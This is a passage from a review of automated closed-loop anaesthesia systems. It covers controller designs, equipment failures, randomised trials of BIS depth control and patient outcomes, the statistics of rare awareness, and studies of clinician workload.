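- iControl-RP, a Canadian system, lets the user choose a baseline remifentanil rate.

All three systems treat a rise in the BIS as a sign of pain. This link is doubtful, because a review cited by Aubouin–Pairault and colleagues found no correlation between changes in the BIS and painful stimuli. A patient in pain may therefore have a normal BIS, and none of these systems would then respond.

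The Colombian system uses blood pressure and heart rate instead. It measures changes from the patient's baseline, because a pressure that is normal for one person may be low for another. The anaesthesiologist can also press a button to give extra remifentanil before a painful step. Blood pressure and heart rate change for many reasons besides pain. A drug that raises blood pressure would look like a pain response, so the anaesthesiologist can switch the system to plain TCI when giving one.

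A more direct solution is to connect a pain monitor to the pump. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach in 52 adults having burn surgery, using an index based on heart-rate variability. The monitor's accuracy limits how well such a loop can work, and *Development, Validation, and Comparison of a Novel Nociception/Anti-Nociception Monitor* (2024) describes the loops for hypnosis and muscle relaxation as mature but pain monitors as still under development.

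### Fixed-rule, model-based and learned controllers

A PID controller with preset gains is a fixed rule, because it applies the same formula to every patient. Other fixed rules imitate an anaesthesiologist's reasoning. The Colombian system uses fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp thresholds with gradual ones, so a patient with an index of 51 gets nearly the same response as one with an index of 50. McSleepy, a Canadian system that Hemmerling and colleagues describe, adds rules about the stage of surgery. For example, it stops giving muscle relaxant once a clinician presses a button to show that 20 minutes remain. Engineers can read such rules and work out in advance how the software will respond to a given set of readings.

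Researchers are still developing controllers that follow fixed rules. In *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*, Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues (2026) combine five PID controllers to manage propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium. When a reading leaves its permitted range, their software measures the error from the far end of the range. With limits of 40 and 60, a BIS of 62 would count as 22 points too high instead of 12, so the correction would be stronger. In virtual patients, the new version controlled the BIS better than its predecessor but involved a trade-off in the response to pain.

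Model-based controllers use a simulated patient to set the infusion rate. In model predictive control, the best-known type, the controller calculates how the simulated patient would respond to different sequences of infusion rates over the next few minutes. It applies the first rate in the best sequence, takes a new reading and calculates again. This method makes it easy to include dose limits and to handle two drugs together. The 2025 controller from Raymond and colleagues needs no fixed ratio between propofol and remifentanil, but they tested it on only one simulated patient and assumed that the software had access to the exact drug concentrations in the body.

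A model-based controller can settle at the wrong BIS if its simulated patient differs from the real one. The 2026 version from Raymond and colleagues reduces this problem by calculating changes in the infusion rate, so it does not need the correct final rate in advance, and it estimates the concentrations from the readings. In 1,000 virtual patients, it settled closer to the target than an earlier predictive controller did.

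A more complex controller may gain little over PID. Van Heusden, Ansermino and Dumont (2018) compared a PID controller with a model-based one in *Performance of robust PID and Q-design controllers for propofol anesthesia*, using models of 47 children. The model-based controller overshot less but was slower, and several simulated children took more than five minutes to fall asleep. They concluded that differences between patients were an important limit on performance, and that a more complex controller would help only if it reduced the uncertainty these differences create. An adaptive controller could do this by learning about the patient during the operation. However, Lemos, Caiado and colleagues (2014) warn in *Robust Control of Maintenance-Phase Anesthesia* that adaptive controllers can behave in ways that are hard to anticipate, and that several types have no complete theory to guarantee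 their stability.

Learned controllers derive their dosing rules from data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, trained two cooperating programs, one for propofol and one for remifentanil. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a score for the results. Trying out doses on real patients would be dangerous, so they built a simulator from surgical records. It uses 15 variables, such as age, BIS, blood pressure and drug concentrations, to predict the patient's condition 30 seconds later. In the team's tests, the programs kept patients' readings steadier than the clinicians' recorded dosing had.

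This is encouraging, but a simulator built from records is least reliable for doses that clinicians rarely give, and a learned controller may choose those doses because the simulator wrongly predicts a good result. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) trains programs directly on records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to recommend hourly doses, with the aim of reducing pain and deaths. Sicker patients often receive different doses, so such a program could mistake the effects of illness for the effects of a drug.

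Researchers have not yet tested most machine-learning controllers on real patients. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (2025) lists five machine-learning systems for anaesthesia, four of which were tested only in simulation. The fifth used clinical cases, but it aimed to predict the BIS.

### When the equipment fails or the patient is unusual

Van Heusden, West and colleagues (2014) write in *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia* that "temporary hardware failure can be expected in most clinical cases". They draw on 45 operations with an automated propofol system. In one they call typical, electrocautery (an electric current that cuts tissue and seals blood vessels) interrupted the brain-wave signal after 14 minutes, and the propofol syringe ran out after 27.

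Systems differ in their responses. The table shows what software can do with the signals that monitors and pumps usually provide.

| Problem | What the system can detect | What it can do | What the clinician must notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical interference | Missing readings or poor signal quality | Hold the last rate; if the gap continues, fall back to TCI and sound an alarm | Signs of waking while there is no reading |
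| Muscle activity misread as wakefulness | Strong muscle signals alongside a high BIS | Limit the dose increase and sound an alarm | Whether the patient is really waking |
| Detached sensor | Poor electrode contact or no signal | Hold, then fall back to TCI and sound an alarm | A loose sensor that still gives believable numbers |
| Empty syringe | The pump's end-of-syringe signal | Sound an alarm and pause the loop | How soon the patient needs a new syringe |
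| Disconnected line | Often only a BIS that rises despite higher doses | Raise the dose to its limit, then sound an alarm | Drug leaking outside the vein |
| Sudden blood loss | Falling blood pressure, if the software receives it | Reduce the drugs or hand over control | The bleeding and its cause |
| Unusual patient | A dose or predicted concentration at its limit | Hold at the limit and sound an alarm | Whether the limit suits this patient |

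Holding the last rate works for a short interruption if the last reading was sound. Over a longer period, a constant rate makes the blood concentration slowly rise, because muscle and fat gradually fill with propofol. TCI allows for this by lowering the rate over time, so it is the better fallback, although it cannot detect whether the patient is waking.

Muscle activity is more dangerous than a lost signal because the reading may look valid. Electrical signals from the forehead muscles overlap with fast brain waves and can raise the BIS of an unconscious patient. The controller then gives more propofol. If the muscle activity continues, the error persists and the integral term keeps raising the dose. Software that ignored every such rise could miss a patient who was waking up. The Colombian system's propofol rule includes muscle activity and a measure of how often the brain waves go flat,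 which is a sign of very deep anaesthesia. A clinician can also check for movement, grimacing and the effect of the muscle relaxant.

A pump detects a blocked line by the rise in pressure, but the pressure may not rise unusually when a line comes out of the vein. The pump then appears to work normally, and the drug model's calculation includes propofol that never reached the patient. The predicted brain concentration therefore rises while the patient wakes up. If the clinician reconnects the line without resetting the dose, the patient may suddenly receive propofol at the high rate the controller has reached.

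A loop that uses only the BIS has no direct measure of bleeding. Blood loss can leave the BIS unchanged while blood pressure collapses, and propofol tends to lower the pressure further. In Brescia, the anaesthesiologist watched for blood loss and checked the circulation while the loop ran. Designers can also write safety limits into the controller, and Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues compare three methods of doing so to avoid overdoses and low blood pressure. Such limits can reduce the dose of a drug that is making the situation worse, but someone still has to stop the bleeding and replace the blood.

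For unusual patients, van Heusden and colleagues propose keeping the predicted brain concentration of propofol between 1.5 and 8 mg/l. They expect these limits to affect few patients. When a patient reaches a limit, the anaesthesiologist should decide what to do next. One of their patients roused during induction and needed so much propofol that the predicted concentration reached 8 mg/l. Another cleared the drug slowly and the brain-wave index still showed deep anaesthesia when the predicted concentration fell to 1.5 mg/l, so the lower limit had to come down to 1 mg/l.

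Limits can also cause a fault called integral windup. When the slow-clearing patient's dose reaches the lower limit, the controller cannot reduce it further, but the integral term keeps accumulating error. If the surgeon then causes pain and the BIS rises, the accumulated error delays the increase in dose. Anti-windup methods limit this accumulation. Van Heusden and colleagues simulated three of them. A simple method that adjusts the integral term whenever the dose reaches a limit worked well in every scenario. A more sophisticated method, which relied on a model of the average patient, responded too weakly when the simulated surgeon stimulated a patient with slow clearance.

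## Randomised trials of depth control and patient outcomes

Researchers have tested several closed-loop systems on surgical patients, usually by randomly assigning each patient to either the machine or an anaesthesiologist who adjusts the drugs by hand. These trials give good evidence that machines hold the BIS closer to its target, but little evidence that patients fare better as a result.

Felippe and colleagues pooled 17 of these trials, with 1,898 patients, in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. According to Eichhorn's *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (2026), automation increased the time patients spent within 10 BIS points of the target by 17.6%. Patients also spent less time below a BIS of 40, which indicates very deep anaesthesia, and no more time above 60, where they might wake. Medical Dialogues reports that clinicians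 removed the breathing tube only 1.7 minutes sooner on average. The groups did not differ in their use of propofol or of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

The 17.6% appears to be a difference in percentage points. If manual control kept patients in range 65% of the time, automation would raise this to about 83%. Medical Dialogues gives the gain as about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour operation, which fits this reading because 17.6% of 120 minutes is 21. It also reports that, with a target of 50, time below 40 fell by 17.2%. This fits too, because if the time above 60 stays the same, any extra time in range must come from the time below 40. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from avoiding very deep anaesthesia, which clinicians often accept to make sure that the patient does not wake.

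### Three trials in detail

The AsisTIVA trial by Nagata and colleagues automated all three drugs. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested CONCERT-CL, a Chinese system that adjusts the target of a propofol TCI pump. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (Hua, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested the same system in children aged 1 to 6. In all three trials, the anaesthesiologists in the manual group also had a TCI pump for propofol and a BIS monitor.

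| Trial | Patients analysed | What had to stay in range | Automated | Manual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagata and colleagues | 119 adults in Japan | BIS of 35 to 55, twitch count of 1 and no sign of pain, all at once | 87.2% of the time | 65.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 175 adults in China | BIS of 40 to 60 | 84.1% | 79.9% |
| Hua and colleagues | 119 children in China | BIS of 40 to 60 | 79.9% | 73.6% |

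The 22-point gap in the Japanese trial is the largest, but it combines control of the BIS, pain and muscle relaxation. Pain control contributed little because both groups met that standard almost all the time. The standard was easy to meet, since only sudden rises of 20% in blood pressure and heart rate counted as failures. In the automated group, the BIS was in range 96.4% of the time and the twitch count 90.8%, so muscle relaxation was the harder target even for the software. A twitch count of 0 or 2 was a failure, although Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that relaxation matters less than the other two components and does not need to be steady in some operations. Some of the 22 points may therefore reflect precision that the patients did not need.

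Nagata and colleagues also report that 54 of 60 patients had at least one adverse event with automation, compared with all 60 in the manual group. But they counted every event up to 48 hours after surgery, whatever its cause, and none was severe. Almost every patient had an event, so this outcome is a poor measure of safety. Their earlier trial, with 28 patients in each group, had a smaller gap in adequate anaesthesia (73.2% against 59.9%). Huang (2023), in *Summary of "Safety and efficacy of an automated anesthesia delivery system"*, reports that the groups in that trial did not differ significantly in nausea, shivering, delirium or use of painkillers, and that no device failed.

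CONCERT-CL averages the BIS over three minutes and then raises or lowers the propofol target. Liu and colleagues judged it mainly by a "global score":

global score = (MDAPE + wobble) / share of time with a BIS of 40 to 60

MDAPE is the median distance between a patient's BIS and the target, as a percentage of the target. Wobble measures how much that patient's error varies around its own median. The software's global score averaged 22.2 and the anaesthesiologists' averaged 27.2, where lower is better. With a target of 50, the software's MDAPE of 10.1% is 5.1 BIS points and the anaesthesiologists' 11.7% is 5.8, a difference of less than one point. Wobble was about the same in both groups.

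Maintenance lasted about 200 minutes on average, so CONCERT-CL's advantage was about eight more minutes in range. Patients did not receive significantly less propofol or have their breathing tubes removed sooner. The software changed the propofol target 32 times an hour, and the anaesthesiologists changed it 7 times. Liu and colleagues conclude that the software reduces workload, but unlike another team, they did not measure workload directly.

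Among the children, automation reduced light anaesthesia rather than deep anaesthesia. The median child in the automated group spent 5.3% of the time above a BIS of 60, compared with 10.1% in the manual group, while time below 40 was almost the same. Closed loops therefore do not always produce the pattern seen in the pooled adult trials. Hua and colleagues suggest that less light anaesthesia may help prevent awareness during surgery in children, but their trial was too small to test this. The two groups took about the same time to wake and to leave the recovery unit.

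A fourth trial suggests that automation may help most with the patients whom clinicians find hardest to keep in range. *Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion of Propofol* (2021) covers 204 patients aged over 50. The median time in range was 84% with the closed loop and 74% with manual control. The quarter of patients with the least time in range were there for at most 77% of the time with the closed loop and at most 54% with manual control. Time in range also varied less between patients under automation in the other three trials.

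BIS control improved by 4 to 10 points in the two Chinese trials and this one, well below the pooled average of 17.6. Gains must have been much larger in some of the pooled trials, so the average is a poor guide to the gain at a particular hospital. A department whose anaesthesiologists already use TCI and watch the BIS closely probably has less to gain.

The designs of these trials could also bias their results. Anaesthesiologists know whether they or the system is adjusting the pump, and those who know that researchers are recording the BIS may control it more carefully than usual, which would make automation look less useful. Enthusiasm for a new device could make it look more useful. Liu's team thought registration unnecessary and registered its trial only after it had finished, so outsiders cannot use the registry to check that the team chose its outcomes in advance. *Performance of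 closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, a review by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann of trials published up to November 2022, describes the technology as a research tool whose balance of risk and benefit is uncertain.

### Judging a controller by the index it controls

The main weakness of this evidence is that the trials assess the controller using the same index it is built to control. If muscle activity falsely raises the BIS, the controller may give extra propofol, and the record can still show excellent control even though the patient is too deeply anaesthetised.

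The measure can also be unfair to clinicians. An anaesthesiologist may let the BIS fall to 38 because the blood pressure is steady and the surgeon is about to make a painful cut. That may be a sensible decision, but the time spent at 38 counts as out of range.

The burn-surgery trial by Hureau and colleagues shows that the result depends on what the machine controls. Their loop controlled remifentanil but did not regulate the BIS. The BIS was on target 37% of the time in the automated group and 43% in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, it was below 40 more than half the time.

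Blood pressure and heart rate provide a partial check, because a loop that follows only the BIS does not control them directly. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems*, a review of 20 studies with 1,402 patients, found that blood pressure was in range 88.2% of the time with closed loops and 85.1% with manual control, while heart rate was in range 90.9% and 86.6% of the time. In a two-hour operation, these gains are about four and five minutes. They suggest that steadier drug delivery has some effect beyond the BIS, but they are still measurements made during surgery. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a review of machines that do control blood pressure, cautions against treating time in range as evidence that patients benefit.

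### Whether lighter anaesthesia helps patients

If very deep anaesthesia harms patients, a machine that prevents it should be valuable even if no large enough trial of the machine itself has been run. In observational studies, patients with lower BIS values died more often, which suggested that deep anaesthesia is harmful. However, frail patients may have both a lower BIS and a higher risk of death, and deep anaesthesia often comes with low blood pressure, which could be the real cause of the extra deaths.

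In the Balanced Anaesthesia Study, reported in *Anaesthetic depth and complications after major surgery*, Short, Campbell and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 6,644 patients aged 60 or over, all with serious existing illness, to lighter anaesthesia (a BIS target of 50) or deeper anaesthesia (a target of 35). Within a year, 6.5% of the lighter group and 7.2% of the deeper group had died. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.0 percentage points in favour of lighter anaesthesia to 0.5 points against it, which is compatible with no effect but also with a benefit that would matter to patients. Rates of heart attack, stroke and infection did not differ significantly either.

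The anaesthesiologists reported difficulty reaching the targets in half of the cases. The median BIS was 47.2 in one group and 38.8 in the other, a gap of 8.4 points instead of the intended 15. The smaller gap weakens the comparison, but deaths also did not differ significantly among patients whose average BIS was within five points of the target. The anaesthesiologists' difficulty suggests that holding a chosen depth by hand is hard, which supports the narrower case for automation.

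CONCERT-CL seems unlikely to improve survival, since a gap of 8.4 BIS points in the Balanced trial did not measurably do so. In Liu's trial, the average BIS was 47.6 in both groups, and the software mainly kept patients a little closer to the target. The inference about survival is tentative because an average can hide short periods of extreme depth, which a closed loop might prevent, and because the Balanced trial used inhaled anaesthetics. Short and colleagues say that it provides no information about propofol infusions.

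Delirium, an acute state of confusion, is a more plausible target because it is common in older patients after surgery. *Recent Advances in Preventing and Managing Postoperative Delirium* describes the 2013 CODA trial, in which 921 older patients received either BIS-guided anaesthesia or routine care. BIS guidance reduced delirium by 8.6 percentage points, but delirium was a secondary outcome, staff checked for it only once a day, and the investigators did not report how much data was missing.

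Later trials made postoperative delirium their main outcome. *Effect of electroencephalography-guided anesthetic administration on postoperative delirium among older adults* (Wildes, Mickle and colleagues, 2019) reported the ENGAGES trial, which cast doubt on the benefit of brain-wave guidance. Its Canadian successor, reported in *Electroencephalography-Guided Anesthesia and Delirium in Older Adults After Cardiac Surgery* (2024), is especially relevant to closed-loop systems because guidance clearly changed the brain waves. Guidance cut the median time with suppressed (nearly flat) brain waves from 11.7 minutes to 4.0, yet delirium affected 18.15% of the guided patients and 18.10% of those who received usual care. With 1,140 patients, the trial could not rule out a difference of up to about 4.6 percentage points in either direction.

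A WashU Medicine statement about the Canadian trial suggests that delirium is more likely to result from factors such as surgical pain and inflammation. If that is right, a controller could not prevent much delirium by adjusting propofol. The Canadian patients received inhaled anaesthetics, so a benefit specific to propofol remains possible, but its proponents would have to demonstrate it.

### Closed-loop trials that tested thinking and memory

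Two trials have looked for such a benefit directly. In the 2021 trial, patients over 50 took a set of psychological tests before surgery and again within 72 hours afterwards. A fall of more than 20% on at least three scores was diagnosed as a neurocognitive disorder, which occurred in 13% of the 143 closed-loop patients and 16% of the 61 manual patients. The closed-loop group received less propofol and spent more time in range. The relative risk was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 1.57, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a substantial increase in risk.

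Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020), in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, ran three closed loops at once. One controlled propofol and remifentanil, another gave fluids, and a third adjusted the ventilator. They randomly assigned 90 patients aged 60 or over in Brussels to manual or closed-loop control and measured the change in their scores on a 30-point cognitive test. After a week, the median patient had lost one point in the manual group and none in the closed-loop group (P = 0.033).

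This is weak evidence of a benefit. The groups had slightly different scores before surgery, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 0.7 points, which could have been due to chance (P = 0.14). More specific tests of memory and the ability to suppress automatic responses found no difference. Joosten and colleagues accept that a one-point change would probably be unnoticeable in daily life. Even if the effect were real, the trial could not show which of the three loops caused it.

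The staffing of the trial makes the comparison harder to interpret. Three of the investigators managed all the closed-loop patients, while colleagues outside the study managed the others. The investigators also overrode the software's upper dose limit for propofol in 9 of 45 patients and for remifentanil in 13. The results therefore describe software supervised by experts who knew when to correct it. The team also included two part-owners of Sironis, whose software ran the fluid loop, and a co-founder of a company that develops brain-guided drug delivery.

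### Harms that are too rare for these trials

Delirium is common enough that a trial of realistic size could detect a reduction. If it affects 18% of patients, a trial with about 1,300 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 14%. Awareness during surgery is far rarer. Short and colleagues cite rates of 0.08% to 0.24% (1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 420) among BIS-monitored patients having major surgery, and they confirmed only one case among their own 6,644 patients.

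The risk of awareness can be above zero even if a trial finds no cases. If each patient has a probability p of being aware, the probability that none of n patients is aware is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest risk reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. For small risks, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

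| Patients without a single case | Highest risk still compatible (3/n) |
| --- | --- |
| 45, the closed-loop group in Brussels | 6.7%, or 1 in 15 |
| 949, half of the patients in the 2026 meta-analysis | 0.32%, or about 1 in 320 |
| 3,750 | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 |

No patient in the Brussels trial reported awareness, but that result is compatible with a risk many times higher than normal. Even if half of the 1,898 pooled patients had a closed loop and none of them was aware, the true risk could still be 0.32%, which is above the range that Short and colleagues cite.

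A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in awareness from 0.2% to 0.1% with automation. That is roughly 25 times as many patients in total as in the 17 pooled trials. Medical Dialogues suggests that closed loops might ease legal concerns about awareness and oversedation, but existing trials are too small to show whether automation reduces cases of awareness, let alone malpractice claims.

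A monitor may also provide some of the protection without a closed loop. A Cochrane review found low-certainty evidence that BIS guidance may reduce awareness compared with relying on clinical signs. The anaesthesiologists in the manual groups described above already had a BIS monitor, so a closed loop would have to improve on manual control with a monitor.

The same limits of size apply to deaths caused by anaesthesia and to rare equipment failures, such as a disconnected line that goes unnoticed. The rule of three also assumes that future patients resemble those in the trial. Liu's team enrolled only patients in the two healthiest classes, Joosten's excluded people with irregular heart rhythms, and Nagata's excluded patients having heart surgery. Even a very large trial with these restrictions would leave the risk unknown for the patients most likely to need an unusual dose.

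## Studies of workload when infusions are automated

Workload is easier to study than rare injuries because every operation involves some, but only one small randomised trial of automated infusion seems to have made workload its main question. It counted what clinicians did with their eyes and hands, which provides little evidence about burnout.

### Four meanings of workload

In writing about automation, "workload" can mean manual tasks, glances at a monitor, perceived effort, or the hours worked or patients treated in a day. A machine can reduce one of these without changing the others.

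| Meaning | How researchers can measure it | Link to burnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand actions, such as changing a pump rate | Counting or timing them | No established link |
| Glances at a monitor | An observer, or glasses that track eye movements | No established link |
| Felt effort | Clinicians' own ratings; speed on a second task | Physicians who report more effort also report more burnout |
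| Hours or patients per day | Rotas and hospital records | Long hours go with burnout; the evidence on patient numbers is weaker |

The usual measure of perceived workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that asks people to rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they performed. The "raw" version averages the ratings without weighting them. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, call it the most widely accepted tool of its kind, but add that few studies have tested its validity in health care.

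A national survey of American physicians used questions from this index and found more burnout among those with higher scores. As with the survey results on support at work, burnout could be the cause rather than the effect, since a burnt-out physician may find the same task more demanding. Still, if automated infusion reduces burnout, the most plausible way is by making the work feel less demanding, because the software does not shorten shifts.

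The kind of work may matter more to anaesthesiologists' satisfaction than the amount. For *Evaluation of the Time Spent by Anesthetist on Clinical Tasks*, Compère, Besnier and colleagues (2022) had observers follow 54 anaesthesiologists at six hospitals in Normandy for 550 hours. The anaesthesiologists rated their satisfaction with each day from 0 to 10. They were less satisfied on days when they were interrupted more (correlation −0.28) or spent more time organising the operating rooms (−0.34). Satisfaction was not clearly related to the number of patients.

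These correlations are modest. Squaring −0.34 gives 0.12, so organisational work accounts for about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Differences between hospitals may also explain some of it. Anaesthesiologists in the private hospitals saw more patients a day than those in the university hospital (10 against 6.7) and were more satisfied (8.0 against 6.7), but they had fewer interruptions and no doubt differed in pay and conditions. Compère's team did not measure burnout.

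If interruptions and organising wear anaesthesiologists out, an infusion controller offers little relief. Nurses, nurse anaesthetists and other doctors caused at least half of the interruptions in Normandy, and a controller's alarms could cause more.

### A trial that counted looks and adjustments

The one trial that focused on workload came from a French team in 2014 and was sponsored by Angers University Hospital. It enrolled 36 patients having planned vascular or chest surgery. A closed loop adjusted the TCI targets for propofol and remifentanil in 18 patients, and an anaesthesiologist adjusted them by hand in the other 18. The goal in both groups was a BIS of 40 to 60 during induction and maintenance.

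An independent observer noted every time the anaesthesiologist looked at the BIS monitor or the controller, and the team counted manual changes to the drug targets. Anaesthesiologists with the closed loop looked less often (P < 0.05) and made fewer changes (P < 0.001), during both induction and maintenance. Their patients spent 94% of the time in the BIS range, compared with 74% under manual control. Average blood pressure was 88 mmHg with the closed loop and 78 mmHg with manual control, although both groups received similar amounts of the two drugs.

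The team concluded that the controller "strikingly frees the anesthesiologist from manual intervention". This is convincing for hand actions, but nearly true by definition, since in a closed loop the machine makes the changes. The drop in looks is more informative, because anaesthesiologists could have spent as long checking the controller as they had spent adjusting the pumps.

The drop in looks could reflect relief from a chore, or it could be an early sign of the inattention that people tend to develop when they watch a reliable machine. The observer did not record whether the anaesthesiologists spent the freed time watching the patient, so the trial does not support the claim that automation improves attention to the rest of the patient's care.

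The design probably also exaggerated the benefit. The protocol required the manual group to hold the BIS between 40 and 60, which may take more checking and adjusting than ordinary practice. The observer and the anaesthesiologists could see which patients had the closed loop, and the anaesthesiologists knew they were being watched. Two investigators held a French patent on the algorithm, although the team declared no personal financial interests. With 18 patients in each group, a few difficult operations could have shifted the averages. The trial did not measure perceived effort, fatigue or burnout.

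Other trials had no observer and used the number of adjustments as a measure of workload. In a trial of a machine that automates the delivery of an anaesthetic vapour, clinicians made 7 adjustments an hour with automation and 15 without it, and the investigators described the lower figure as a "more clinically acceptable workload".

The number of changes that software makes is an even poorer guide to the work it saves. In a trial of deep sedation in intensive care, a closed-loop system changed the propofol and remifentanil rates a combined 79 times an hour or so, while staff in the manual group changed them about 3 times. The software therefore spared staff about 3 changes an hour and made the other 76 for precision. Vasopressor doses also changed more often in the automated group (a median of 36 changes against 12), mostly because patients needed less of these drugs. If nurses made those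 changes by hand, automating propofol and remifentanil gave them more work with vasopressors.

Automation can fail, and the clinician then has to take over. In a French test of automated remifentanil, clinicians had to disengage the device in six (37%) of the operations it managed. A fair measure of workload would include these takeovers.

### How much of the day dose changes occupy

Time-and-motion studies, in which an observer times each task, give a rough upper limit on the manual work that automation could remove. *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care* (Slagle and Weinger, 2009) used records of 172 operations at two teaching hospitals in San Diego between 1998 and 2002. Trained observers sorted everything the in-room clinician did into 37 tasks. The study mainly tested whether reading during surgery makes clinicians less alert, but it also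 shows how they spend their time.

The figures below are for maintenance in a comparison group of 78 operations in which nobody read.

| Task | Share of maintenance |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping the record | 16.2% |
| Watching the monitors | 15.4% |
| Watching the operation | 8.0% |
| Adjusting intravenous lines and infusions | 4.3% |
| Preparing drugs | 3.1% |
| Adjusting the anaesthesia machine | 2.5% |

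Record-keeping took nearly four times as long as adjusting infusions. Many hospitals have since automated much of this record-keeping, which probably saved more manual work than closed-loop infusion could.

Fraind reports in *Task Analysis of IV Administration Processes* that, in 20 complete non-cardiac operations, clinicians adjusted the flow of a drip or infusion 19 times on average and took 6.2 seconds each time. That is about 118 seconds, or 1.1% of an operation that lasted roughly three hours. In heart surgery, clinicians programmed an infusion pump 18 times on average before the patient went onto the heart-lung machine, at about 20 seconds a time, for a total of six minutes.

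Neither study focused on anaesthesia by continuous propofol infusion. In the non-cardiac operations Fraind studied, clinicians spent an average of only 15 seconds on syringe pumps during maintenance. A better estimate for propofol has to combine these timings with the number of dose changes in a propofol trial. Anaesthesiologists in the manual group of the CONCERT-CL trial changed the propofol target 7 times an hour. If remifentanil needs as many changes, which is a guess, the total for both drugs is 14 an hour.

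The average operation in Slagle and Weinger's comparison group lasted 152 minutes, including 92 minutes of maintenance. Three such operations fit into an eight-hour day and include 4.6 hours of maintenance in total.

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Time per day | Share of 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraind's counts | 3 operations × 19 changes × 6.2 seconds | 6 minutes | 1.2% |
| Two drugs, quick changes | 14 changes × 4.6 hours × 6.2 seconds | 7 minutes | 1.4% |
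| Slagle and Weinger's time shares | 4.3% × 276 minutes | 12 minutes | 2.5% |
| Two drugs, slow changes | 14 changes × 4.6 hours × 20 seconds | 21 minutes | 4.5% |

Dose changes therefore take up between 1% and 5% of the day for a clinician who stays with the patient. Some operations need more dose changes. In a trial of another closed-loop system, manual control required a median of 30 changes to the propofol rate per patient, which the investigators said took considerable time and attention. At 20 seconds each, these changes would take 10 minutes per patient.

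The share is even smaller for an anaesthesiologist who supervises others. In the public hospitals that Compère's team observed, each anaesthesiologist covered two operating rooms, with a nurse anaesthetist in each.

Time spent adjusting the pump doesn't include the thinking that each change requires. An anaesthesiologist has to notice that the BIS is drifting, decide whether the reading is real and remember to check whether the new dose worked. Some of the 15.4% of maintenance time spent watching monitors goes to this task. But automation could save only part of that time, because the same screens show blood pressure, oxygen and heart rhythm, and the developers of AsisTIVA want someone to watch their system continuously.

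Workload ratings suggest that automation has little effort to remove during a routine operation. Slagle and Weinger's observers asked clinicians at random moments to rate their workload from 6 to 20. The average during maintenance was 9.0 in operations where the clinician did not read. Clinicians read in 35% of all operations, for about a quarter of maintenance on average, and ratings fell to 7.9 while they were reading. They seem to read when they have little else to do, so a closed-loop system mainly removes work from maintenance, when they already have time to spare.

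The same study tested spare attention with a second task. A red light came on at random intervals of 7 to 15 minutes, and the clinician had to signal when they noticed it. People tend to respond more slowly when their main task is absorbing. The average response took just under 30 seconds, whether or not the clinician had been reading. A closed loop that freed attention might shorten this time, but a small trial would probably fail to detect the change because response times varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 40 seconds.

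Induction is more hectic. In another study, observers recorded nurse anaesthetists performing 98 tasks an hour during induction. The nurses were interrupted 6.2 times an hour and spent about half of their task time doing more than one thing. A controller may take over some of the dosing at this stage, but someone still has to secure the airway, give other drugs and deal with the interruptions.

These averages are seriously limited because Slagle and Weinger included only daytime operations on patients in the three healthiest classes, and 83% of the clinicians were trainees. An unstable patient at night may need constant changes of dose while the anaesthesiologist is also dealing with other problems. Automation could reduce workload more in such operations than the averages suggest, although the AsisTIVA software excludes some of the patients most likely to need such operations.

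### The same gap in intensive care

Intensive-care units have a longer record of randomised trials of machines that adjust treatment by themselves, so they offer a check on the workload argument. Goossen, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes*, reviewed 51 randomised trials of ventilators that change their own settings. Only 16 reported on workload. By the review's classification, 15 of those found an improvement and one found no difference.

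This evidence is weaker than it looks because the trials measured only parts of staff workload. Most counted manual changes to the ventilator, while a few counted alarms or blood tests, or timed how long staff spent at the machine. A nurse who makes fewer ventilator changes may spend the time saved on another patient's drips. Goossen and colleagues conclude that nobody has studied staff workload in enough detail, and they want future trials to use scores that cover most of a nurse's tasks.

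Research on automated oxygen control leads to a similar conclusion. In *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, Mól, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found 21 trials, seven of which examined workload, defined as the number of manual adjustments or the time spent making them. They pooled four trials and report a mean reduction of 4.94 (95% confidence interval 2.61 to 7.28), but rate the certainty as low.

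Automation saved about five adjustments per patient, if adjustments are the unit, as seems likely. The observation period was 24 hours in one of the four trials, 48 hours in another and four days in a third, so the pooled figure does not correspond to any fixed period of work. Saving five adjustments in a day is a small convenience, and a nurse would hardly notice it over four days. Yet the review's conclusion describes the result as a possible reduction in "healthcare workload", which suggests far more. The evidence for automated infusion also relies on a count instead of a measure of the burden on staff.

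### Burnout as an outcome

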